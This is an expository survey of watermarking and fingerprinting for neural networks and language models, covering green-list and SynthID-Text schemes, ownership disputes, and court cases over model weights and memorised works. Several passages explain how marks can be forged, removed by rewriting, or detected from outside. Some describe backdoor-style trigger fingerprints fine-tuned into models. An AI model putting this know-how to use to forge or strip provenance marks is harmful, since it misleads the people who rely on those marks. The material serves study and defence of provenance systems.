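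Alternatively, the judge can choose the triggers. For a mark like Adi's, the judge has to give every owner a trigger set before training, even though few will have a dispute. For a fingerprint, the judge can wait until a dispute arises and needs only a dated commitment to the owner's network. DAWN's triggers come from customers' questions, so the judge can't choose them.

The suspect can also make the network harder to fool by training it in advance on altered pictures. In one test this cut the false match on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 32.5%, still just above the usual threshold for Adi's method. Accuracy fell by about three points, and this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

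The remedies compare with those for media as follows:

| Remedy | Stops keys made afterwards | Stops claims prepared in advance | Third party needed | Counterpart in media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Not since 2023 | Untested | None | None |
| Message equal to the key's hash | Yes | Yes, but the judge must read the weights | None | Mark derived from a hash of the original |
| Mark from a signature, set in first training | Adding one ruins the network | Untested | Someone to vouch for the public key | Signed marks |
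| Dated commitment | Yes | No | Timestamping service or registry | Timestamped originals |
| Judge tests unrelated networks | Only with dated keys | Usually | The judge | Scoring unmarked images |
| Judge chooses the triggers | Yes | Yes | The judge, before each release | Registry that signs each mark |

A dated commitment that covers the network itself also lets the judge compare the claimant's weights directly with the suspect's, if the suspect hands them over. The mark then matters mostly when the judge can only send inputs to the suspect's network on a server, and false triggers do the most harm in that case.

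### Language models

Recent work on language models has focused much more on suspects who hide a copy than on owners who lie. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for copying that uses multiple-choice questions. For each question, the owner picks an answer that their model rarely gives, then searches for extra text that makes the model give it. A suspect model that gives many of these answers to the same prompts probably derives from the owner's. Across four families of models, a derived model outscored an independently trained one about 98.6% of the time on average.

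Wu and colleagues stop their search early because they found that pushing it too far made the extra text work on unrelated models too. A dishonest owner could keep searching, much as Liu's accuser did with pictures. The recorded answers would therefore need a date, and someone would have to test them on unrelated models.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a mark in how a model organises meaning when it writes about a chosen subject, rather than in fixed replies to secret questions. The test recognised the marked models under all 57 conditions and found no match in any unmarked model tried. A new model trained on the marked one's answers also passed the ownership threshold when only 5% of those answers concerned the chosen subject. These results suggest that accidental matches are unlikely, but they don't cover a claimant who picks the subject after studying someone else's model.

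The hashed mark offers the clearest protection against false claims of ownership. Yao and colleagues embedded it in two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with almost no loss of quality, but they ran the forging tests only on an image network. Checking the mark also requires access to the suspect model's weights.

A forger may also want to blame a company for something its model never wrote. This is the copy attack on pictures applied to output watermarks, which mark the text a model generates. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports that forgeries succeeded 75% and 67% of the time in two tests when the provider used a single key, and 26% of the time or less when it chose at random among several secret keys for each response. An attacker who learns the mark from many responses picks up a mixture of keys, and the detector can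 treat that mixture as a sign of forgery.

Liu's control test is much harder to run on language models. A judge can train ten small image classifiers in an afternoon, but GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, according to Yao and colleagues. The judge would have to use models that other companies have published. Those may have learned from much of the same public text as the model in dispute, so it is hard to tell how unrelated they are.

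## 2022 to 2026: marks in language models and in what they write

Language models gave content watermarking a new purpose, which is to show that a machine helped write a text, whereas a photographer marks a picture to show who made it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of two other ways to identify such text. A provider could store everything its model writes and look up suspect passages, but it would then be keeping all its customers' conversations. It could also train a classifier to recognise machine-written text, but classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often, and will probably get worse as models write more like people.

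In 1994 the Bell Labs group hid marks in the spacing of printed text, but anyone could remove them by retyping the page. A language model can put a mark in its choice of words, and that mark survives copying and pasting.

### Counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Often several tokens would do equally well, and a secret key can influence which one the model picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces one family of such methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

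*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early scheme. Before each new token, a program hashes the previous token with a secret rule and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the model never uses a red token. A person who doesn't know the lists picks a red token about half the time, so the chance of writing *T* tokens in a row without a red one is 1/2ᵀ.

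That rule damages the text when only one word will do. After "Barack", the next token is almost always "Obama", and half of all keys would forbid it. Kirchenbauer's group therefore proposed a softer version that adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. This multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. Suppose the model has written "The soup was" and is choosing among four words:

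| Next word | List | Probability without the mark | Probability with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | red | 40% | 11% |
| good | green | 30% | 62% |
| thick | red | 20% | 6% |
| salty | green | 10% | 21% |

The chance of a green word rises from 40% to 83%. If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99.9%, its probability only falls to 99.3%. The rule therefore mainly affects the text where several words are plausible. The lists also depend on the preceding word, so the model doesn't favour "good" everywhere.

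To check a text, the owner of the key works out the lists again and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model. If *G* of *T* tokens are green and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 1/2, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at *z* = 4, or about 128 green tokens. An unmarked passage passes it about three times in 100,000. When they generated passages of this length with δ = 2, the average was 159.5 green tokens, for a *z* of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages.

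At the same rate of about 80% green, *z* is 0.6√*T*, so a text needs only about 45 tokens to reach the threshold. Most of the passages that the detector missed left the model little choice, for example when it was repeating a human text it had memorised. Of the 500 passages, the detector caught all 375 that gave the model the most choice.

With a threshold of 4, a platform that checked a million human posts a day would wrongly flag about 30 of them. The calculation assumes that whether one token is green is independent of the others, which is false if a text repeats a phrase that happens to be green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of words only once.

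By their calculation, someone would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the mark, so it survives a few corrections but not a thorough rewrite.

### SynthID-Text

The green list makes some words more likely than they would be without the mark, which can lower the quality of the text. Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that it was extending its image mark to text, and Dathathri and colleagues published the method in *Nature* that October. The method leaves the probability of each word unchanged when averaged over all keys.

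The method uses the secret key and the last four tokens to give every candidate token a random score of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie. If the candidates are "hot" at 60% and "good" at 40%, both draws are "hot" 36% of the time, both are "good" 16% of the time, and the draws differ the remaining 48% of the time.

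| Score of "hot" | Score of "good" | Chance that "hot" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average chance of choosing "hot" is 60%, the same probability the model gave it. But the winning word's own score averages 0.62, above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the detector tests for that excess. If "hot" had a probability of 99%, the average score would be 0.505, leaving almost no excess to detect.

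One such match leaves only a faint mark, so the method runs a tournament. The winners of the first round meet in a second with fresh random scores, and so on, usually for 30 rounds. Each round leaves less choice among the candidates, so later rounds strengthen the mark less. The detector averages the scores from every token and round, which makes 6,000 scores for 200 tokens and 30 rounds. If these behaved like fair coin flips, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.0065, and an average of 0.526 would give a *z* of about 4.

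If the same four tokens recur in a response, the program leaves the next token unmarked, because reusing the same scores would distort the text. Even so, answers to the same question will vary slightly less than they would without the mark. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the mark easier to detect but changes the model's probabilities.

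In their tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best rival of each type, including the soft green list. They also adapted it to speculative sampling, a common way to speed up language models, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Operators must choose between a version that keeps the mark at full strength and one that keeps all the speed.

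In the live trial, Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers across nearly 20 million responses and found no statistically significant differences. People who compared the two kinds of answer side by side also saw no difference in quality. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure of quality, but a sample this large would probably have revealed any harm that users cared about. Google then put the mark into Gemini.

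Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. Marks of this type may therefore weaken as models improve, unless the texts are longer.

### Marks in use in 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to make generated content identifiable by machine. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models, and about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on how to meet it, according to Anthropic. Transparency rules also took effect in California that week, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that China has mandatory labelling rules as well. Publishers have a separate duty under the EU law to disclose AI-generated text, but generally only if it informs the public on certain matters of public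 interest and no person with legal responsibility for it has genuinely reviewed it.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. It marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed many models from before August, though the mark may be unreliable on some of them if a developer changes how randomly the model chooses words. For pictures and other files, Claude attaches the signed Content Credentials described in the first section. Google's SynthID covers text, photographs, sound and video, according to United Nations University.

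OpenAI announced its own plans on 5 October. Its system, which Abu-Fadel (2026) calls textGrain in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, marks text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, only in the EU. Developers elsewhere can turn it on. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that editing weakened the mark in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

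Claude's mark is the same for every customer, so it is not a tracing mark. Anthropic states that the mark identifies no user and has no bearing on who owns a text. A detection means that Claude was probably involved at some point, either as writer or as editor. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office could put an AI signature on its own press release by having Claude clean it up. The risk is small if Claude only corrects the punctuation, because nearly all the words are still the writer's and there is little for the mark to attach to. A translation carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word.

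Code and factual passages carry less of the mark because the model has fewer choices about what to write next. Short passages may carry too little of it to detect, and each company's key detects only that company's mark. The absence of a mark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote something.

### Looking for a mark without the key

Most people can't check whether Claude's text is marked. In December 2026 Anthropic's detector was still in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some companies. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find the mark from outside, using only questions and answers.

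The idea comes from an earlier test by other researchers. A mark like SynthID-Text favours certain words after certain tokens, and these preferences stay the same as long as the key does. The tester gives the model the start of a sentence, ending in a particular string of digits, and asks it to continue with a random word from a list of four. If the mark is present, changing the digits should shift the model's choice in the same way however the sentence begins.

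Ten versions of this test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, found no mark. Desyatirikov then experimented on a small open model and found one way the test could miss a mark. The marking program skips any string of tokens that has appeared before. If it counts the user's question as part of the text so far, it will treat digits copied from the question as a repeat and leave the next word unmarked. The test checks that word, so it would miss the mark even though the mark is active in the rest of the text.

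In a new test, the question gave a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked the model to write it without them, so the unspaced string first appeared when the model wrote it. Across nine versions of the number that differed only in the last digit, the share of answers in which Fable chose its favourite fruit varied by up to 57 percentage points. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which were unmarked at the time, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

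The result was inconclusive under the conditions Desyatirikov had set beforehand, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points on the same test, apparently because it associated certain digits with certain fruits.

Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the two older models to its list. Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points on the same questions, without refusing any, and its pattern across the nine digits closely matched Fable's. A shared key would produce that match, unlike a quirk of Fable's own. Haiku 4.5, also on the list by then, still showed nothing, and nobody has explained why. Desyatirikov concludes that a mark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour. Reaching that conclusion without the key took thousands of questions, a control model and a lucky change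 in Anthropic's policy.

### Models that learn the mark

A watermark in a model's output can also be evidence that another model was trained on that output. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that if Alice's service marks its text and Bob trains a model on that text, Bob's model picks up a trace of the mark, called radioactivity. Alice can look for this trace with the same detector she uses on text.

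"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive", a 2024 paper co-written by Pierre Fernandez, tested whether training on a marked model's output leaves a detectable trace. A language model was fine-tuned on instructions and answers that a marked model had written. The detector found the trace with a p-value below one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. When the text had no mark, it was hard to tell in realistic conditions whether a model had been trained on it.

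Alice can detect even a very faint trace, because she can collect as much of the suspect model's writing as she likes. If Bob's model picks green tokens 52% of the time instead of 50%, nobody could tell from one paragraph. Over 10,000 tokens, though, the excess is 200 green tokens and the standard deviation is 50, so *z* is 4.

Uchida's mark, by contrast, did not survive distillation, because it barely affected the network's answers. An output watermark can survive because it is part of the answers. DAWN also put its mark in the answers in 2019, but it had to give customers some wrong labels. A language model can instead carry the mark in its choices between equally good words.

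*Radioactive* traces are limited evidence of extraction because they show that Bob's model learned from Alice's text, but not how he got the text. Since August 2026, people have been posting marked Claude text all over the web, so a company that trains on web pages could pick up a trace without using Claude. As the 2024 paper acknowledges, a trace also doesn't show whether Bob copied Alice's weights.

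The trace may also disappear with further training. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes experiments in which new models learned to write marked text by imitating a marked model, but lost the ability after further training on normal text. Marks that change the text least took the most examples to learn, which may be a problem for SynthID-Text, whose appeal is that it changes the text so little. The experiments also suggest that someone could forge a company's mark by training another model to write with it.

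### Marks in open-weight models

The marks described so far are added when a model picks its next word. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs that step on their own computer and can leave the mark out, so a mark in such a model has to be in the weights.

The most direct method adapts the trigger sets of 2018. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a fixed, unusual reply to each of several secret questions, then puts the questions to a suspect service and checks for exactly those replies. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) places Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Scalable Fingerprinting in this group. Their designers call all three fingerprints, although each embeds a mark in the model. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that other researchers call the same technique backdoor watermarking.

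An unrelated model is very unlikely to give a particular strange reply by accident, so false positives should be rare if the owner chose the replies in advance and an unrelated model has no reason to prefer them. But the questions and replies look odd, which may help a suspicious operator filter them out. Exact matching also fails if different settings or further training change the reply even slightly.

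Hwang and colleagues worked on a method that Gloaguen and others published in 2026. It combines a green list with training. The owner trains the model to imitate a marked version of itself, but only in one secret area, such as French. The owner then asks a suspect service many ordinary questions in French and counts the green tokens in the answers.

Gloaguen's group had reported little loss of quality. Hwang and colleagues found that this was partly because the group had measured quality with tasks such as multiple-choice questions. On a model with eight billion weights, accuracy in French fell only from 64% to 61%, but when the model wrote stories in French, its average score from an AI judge fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10. The perplexity of its text, a measure of how poorly another model predicts it, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Legitimate French-speaking users would certainly notice the drop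 in quality. Halving δ from 4 to 2 still left the perplexity at more than double the original, and at δ = 1 the mark was too weak to detect.

Their own version boosts a green word only if the model considers it nearly as likely as its first choice. In the soup example, "good" would get the boost because it is almost as likely as "hot", but "salty" would not. This makes the mark much sparser. A detector judging a single paragraph might miss it, but an owner testing a model can keep asking questions to collect more text. The tests used 1,000 questions with answers of up to 200 tokens. If all 200,000 tokens counted and a quarter of the vocabulary was green, 25.4% green tokens instead of 25% would be enough for a *z* of 4. In two settings on the eight-billion-weight model, perplexity rose by only 2% and 4%.

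A threshold of 4 is enough for an honest owner who fixed the key beforehand, but Bob, the impostor of the earlier sections, could find a passing key in about 30,000 tries. The owner can reach a much higher threshold by asking more questions.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, put their mark in the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. This text has more room for a mark because it is longer and more varied than the final answer. In mathematical problems they tie the mark to the digits, which matter most for the result, so that removing the mark should also harm the reasoning. They report that the mark survives fine-tuning and quantisation (rounding the weights so that the model needs less memory). To find it, the owner needs a service that returns the probabilities of the likeliest next words, so the method doesn't work on the many services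 that return only text.

### When the owner can read the weights

If the suspect model is available for download, the owner can look inside it for a mark. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, hide a message in the values that a middle layer produces while the model reads a chosen set of texts. DeepSigns did something similar for image networks in 2018. The new idea is to put the mark in directions in these values that matter for the model's task, so that an attacker can't simply erase them, and that change little when someone compresses the model. They leave out the most important directions because marking those damaged the model.

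The detector read every bit correctly in five language models before any changes, and between 87.5% and 100% of the bits after fine-tuning or quantisation. These percentages are all multiples of an eighth, which suggests a message of only 8 bits. An unmarked model would get at least seven of eight right about once in 28 tries, so the bits alone are weak evidence. The detector also scores how strongly the values lean in the right directions. In one case, fine-tuning cut a DeepSeek model's score from 3.75 to 0.66, below the 1.37 of an unmarked Qwen model. Scores on different models may not be strictly comparable, but this result would be hard to rely on in court.

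An owner can still use a fingerprint for a model that was never marked. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes one from the weights without running the model. In each layer, the method takes one large table of weights and measures how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. It reduces these measurements to a single number, which is low if a few directions dominate and high if many matter. Averaging these numbers within eight groups of layers, from first to last, gives a fingerprint of eight numbers. To compare two models, the method scores how closely their fingerprints rise and fall together, from 0 to 1.

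In a first comparison, models adapted from the same original scored at least 0.97 against it, and unrelated ones scored at most 0.23. The method separated the two groups less clearly in a larger set of 120 pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, it recognised 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. Eight numbers are probably too few to support an accusation of theft, since two unrelated models can easily show a similar trend from their first layers to their last. Someone could also lower the score by deliberately altering the relevant weights, although large changes made the model noticeably worse.

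The table compares the main results. The row for Hwang's method refers to settings that the detector still recognised after every change in the tests.

| Method | What the owner needs | After fine-tuning | After quantisation | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green words in one language (Hwang and colleagues) | Answers to many questions | Detected | Detected | About 3 in 100,000 |
| Message in internal values (Ding and colleagues) | The weights | 87.5% to 100% of bits | 87.5% to 100% of bits | 1 in 28 for seven of 8 bits |
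| Fingerprint from the weights (He and colleagues) | The weights | Similarity of 0.97 or more | Similarity of 0.91 or more | 4 in 90 |

None of these main tests includes merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, for example by averaging them. Merging takes no training and is a common way to make new open-weight models. He and colleagues leave it for further study and mention MergePrint, a method other researchers designed to survive merging.

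Fingerprints that need only a model's answers have also improved. Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice test ranked a derived model above an unrelated one 98.6% of the time, compared with 79% to 91% for three earlier fingerprints. One of the earlier fingerprints looked for an exact reply that only the original model would give, so it missed fine-tuned or quantised versions. Another compared whole sentences and failed when the wording changed. Wu's test avoids this problem by accepting only the letters A to D and counting anything else as a miss. Like the weight fingerprint, it works on models that have already been released.

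## 2023 to 2026: who owns a trained model, and what evidence has settled disputes

A mark can show that one model derives from another, but that helps the owner only if the law protects the model. Uchida's group set that question aside in 2018. Courts have since answered parts of it, most clearly in a Beijing case that involved no watermark.

### Grounds for a claim

Copyright fits model weights badly. American law protects original expression by a human author. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused to protect the white pages of a telephone directory, however much work the publisher had put into them, so the cost of training a model doesn't help its owner claim copyright. Engineers choose the design, the data and the training settings, but an algorithm computes every weight, and nobody can predict the values. Photographers also leave much of the work to a machine, but their choices are visible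 in the picture. Weights are closer to the settings of a machine, and American copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. It does cover the training code as software, but a pirate can take the weights without copying the code.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that material made with AI qualifies for copyright only where a human determined enough of the expression. Its May report, on AI training, considered whether a model's weights could be copies of the works used to train it. No US court seems to have decided whether a model's developer owns a copyright in its weights.

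British law is in principle more favourable to companies that claim ownership of a model. Its 1988 copyright act treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, which could describe a company that trains a network. The EU has a separate right for makers of databases, but its Court of Justice held in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that only money spent gathering and checking existing data counts towards this right, not money spent creating data. Training creates the weights, so the database right probably doesn't cover them.

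Trade secret law suits weights much better, because its protection doesn't depend on who wrote them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Weights on a company's own servers fit this description, but published weights don't. The act also allows people to work out a secret by reverse engineering, so a customer could argue that distillation is lawful. The owner could answer that opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation, which the act forbids.

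Licences are the usual protection for open-weight models. A licence binds only those who accept it, so it does not bind someone who gets leaked weights from a stranger. Even a clear breach may be hard to pursue in the United States. Genius lost its contract claim over copied lyrics because the court saw it as in substance a copyright claim, and a model owner who sues over copied answers might face the same objection.

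### Douyin against Yiruike

The remaining ground is unfair competition, which Chinese courts have applied to a copied network. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect on 15 June 2020 that turns a live picture of a user into a manga character. Douyin had trained the effect's network on characters drawn by artists, matched with data from real people. Fifty days later, Yiruike added a similar effect to its B612 camera app. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

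According to *科技法治典型案例集*, an official collection of exemplary cases from Beijing, the two effects produced pictures with the same overall style, facial details and flaws. Technical experts then compared the networks and found that their structure, convolution layer data, resolution and activation functions were almost identical. Uchida's group had hidden its mark in the filters of convolution layers.

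Yiruike replied that it had commissioned another company to develop its effect independently. The court required Yiruike to prove this, but Yiruike never produced adequate records of the design, the training data or the tuning. The trial court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court dismissed the appeal on 31 March 2025. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the appeal court based the protection on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law rather than copyright. Douyin owned a competitive interest, which it had earned by investing in the model and gaining users from it.

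The appeal judges found it highly probable that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, because Yiruike could have had access to the model, the two companies' models matched, and Yiruike had no evidence of its own research. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that China's highest court then put the ruling on a list meant to make other courts decide similar cases the same way.

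A hidden mark would have added little here, because the matching weights were already strong evidence and the shared flaws served as a fingerprint. The burden of proof also largely replaced the probability calculations that watermark designers rely on, because an honest developer can usually produce training records and a copier can't. This approach requires access to the suspect's weights. Yiruike's effect worked in real time in a phone app, so its network was presumably in the app, where experts could extract it. If the network had run only on a server, Douyin would have needed a court order to get the weights or would have had to rely on the pictures.

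The Beijing collection also warns against applying the ruling too broadly. It says courts should accept similarities that come from public research or legitimate improvements, or that accompany substantial differences in function, and that unfair competition law cannot settle every dispute over new technology.

Another case in the collection suggests how the same law might treat an open-weight model. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and released 200 of them under an open-source licence. A competitor offered those 200 hours for download on its own site. The Beijing Internet Court found no copyright, because the selection and arrangement of the recordings weren't original, and no trade secret, because the company had published the data. It still ruled for the company, because ignoring an open-source licence breached the business ethics of the trade, and awarded 100,000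 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in costs. A developer of open weights could make nearly the same argument against a competitor that ignored its licence.

The company also held an official certificate registering the data as its own. The court accepted this as preliminary evidence that the company held the data and had collected it lawfully, but the competitor could rebut it. This is the closest any court in these cases came to relying on a registry, which Adelsbach's group had proposed for marked pictures in 2003.

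### Whose works a model contains

Other lawsuits are about whether a model contains copies of somebody else's works, which doesn't decide who owns the model. A developer could have a valid claim against someone who stole the model and still owe money to the songwriters whose lyrics the model memorised. Under the reasoning of the Munich court described below, the thief would be copying those lyrics too.

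GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". LG München I's judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers gathered their evidence. They asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and then asked for the chorus and the verses. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off so the words had to come from the model.

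This resembles a test with a trigger set, although nobody planted the triggers. Songwriters wrote the lyrics long before the dispute, and a model that had never seen them could hardly produce them by chance. Neither side disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data. The model's answers were altered versions of the lyrics, but the court found that comparing the answers with the originals was enough to prove memorisation.

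The court held that a memorised text is a reproduction under copyright law even if it is spread across the model's parameters and nobody can locate it. OpenAI had relied on the German exception for text and data mining. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court accepted that this exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not the training itself. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because the users' simple questions hadn't provoked the copying. OpenAI has to stop the infringement, disclose its revenues from it and pay damages. It appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

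On 31 July 2026 the same regional court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), Suno denied copying works directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The same report says that the ruling isn't final and that the OpenAI appeal was still open. Suno must pay damages, but the amount has not been settled, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

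A London court reached a different result a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the generated pictures. Farmaki (2025) notes that Stability AI had by then blocked the prompts that produced those pictures.

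Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible, such as model weights, can be an "article" under the 1988 act. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by IRIS Merlin, and were purely the product of patterns learned in training. Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the appeal in 2026.

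The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had nine texts that the model reproduced with little prompting, while Smith found no stored copies on the evidence before her. The Copyright Office drew the same distinction in its May 2025 report, taking the view that copying weights can infringe the rights in a training work if the model has memorised a substantial part of that work's protected expression. Whether weights infringe therefore has to be decided work by work. If British courts decided that weights have their own copyright, Smith's reading of "article" might let model owners stop people from importing pirated copies.

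Getty did win on one point because of a visible watermark. Some Stable Diffusion images carried a copy of the mark that Getty's subsidiary iStock prints across its previews to discourage people from using them without paying. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that the judge found trade mark infringement in a handful of images. The model had apparently trained on so many marked previews that it learned to reproduce the mark. The copied marks were evidence of what the model had trained on, but not of where the training took place. After the ruling, Getty told BusinessCloud that without transparency rules even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their works.

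### Accusations between developers

Most disputes over copied models never go to court. Developers make their accusations in public, and the evidence ranges from mistakes that both models make to records that only the accuser can see.

| Dispute | Evidence of copying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | The leaked files were Meta's own | Hosts removed material; no ruling |
| Mistral, 2024 | Answers like those of a Mistral model | Mistral confirmed the leak |
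| Llama3-V, 2024 | A rare skill, shared errors and nearly equal weights | Two developers apologised |
| Pangu, 2025 | Similar statistics in the weights | Huawei denies copying |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | OpenAI's unpublished evidence | DeepSeek denies deliberate copying |
| Three Chinese developers, 2026 | Anthropic's account records | Unresolved |

Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week, someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices under the DMCA, the law that the record industry had cited against Felten. In response to one, the code-sharing site GitHub removed a script by the developer Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights. Presser said publicly that he would contest the notice.

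Meta's notices are weak evidence that it owned the weights. Under the DMCA, a host that receives a valid notice avoids liability by removing the material, without first deciding whether the sender owns a copyright. Meta never had to argue in court that it owned a copyright in the weights. Nobody needed a mark to identify them, since the files were exact copies. A tracing mark could have helped identify the researcher who leaked them, but none figured in the public dispute.

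The next leak did involve a deliberate mark. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He didn't demand the upload's removal, but suggested on its page that the uploader consider giving credit.

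Mensch never explained how the mark worked or whether it had identified the customer. A tracing mark could have done so, as with the Oscar screeners, but Mistral may have known who the customer was because few had that version. For the public, Mensch's admission settled the matter, and nobody contradicted him. He also said that Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so the leaked model combined both companies' work.

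### The bamboo slips

In late May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. They presented it as a cheap rival to the best commercial systems. Users soon noticed that it was nearly the same as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up ModelBest had released shortly before. Its code matched apart from renamed variables, and its weights looked like MiniCPM's with a little random noise added.

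The most persuasive evidence was that Llama3-V could read characters on bamboo slips from China's Warring States period, more than 2,000 years ago, and made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua researchers' model. The researchers had scanned and labelled the slips themselves to train their model, and they hadn't published the data.

Nobody had planted the ability to read ancient script as a mark, but it worked like a good trigger set because the inputs were rare, the training data was private, and an independent team had no way to learn the answers. Shared wrong answers were better evidence than shared right ones, since two models that read the script well would agree on the right ones anyway. Adi's group had required wrong labels for the same reason. The noise was far too weak to disguise the weights, and it may have been an attempt to hide the copying, although it could have been a by-product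 of something else.

The Llama3-V team first replied that it had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens. The two Stanford students, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, then apologised, withdrew the model and said that the third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. The apology settled the dispute within days, and no court considered who owned the weights. Others were free to build on MiniCPM, so the complaint was about missing credit.

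### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE at the end of June 2025. A few days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis claiming that Huawei had continued the training of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training its own model from scratch. The group measured the spread of the weights in each layer's attention matrices and compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

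Huawei's research laboratory, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim. It said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips, had not further trained another company's model, and had followed the licences for some open-source code it used. Reuters reported both sides in July.

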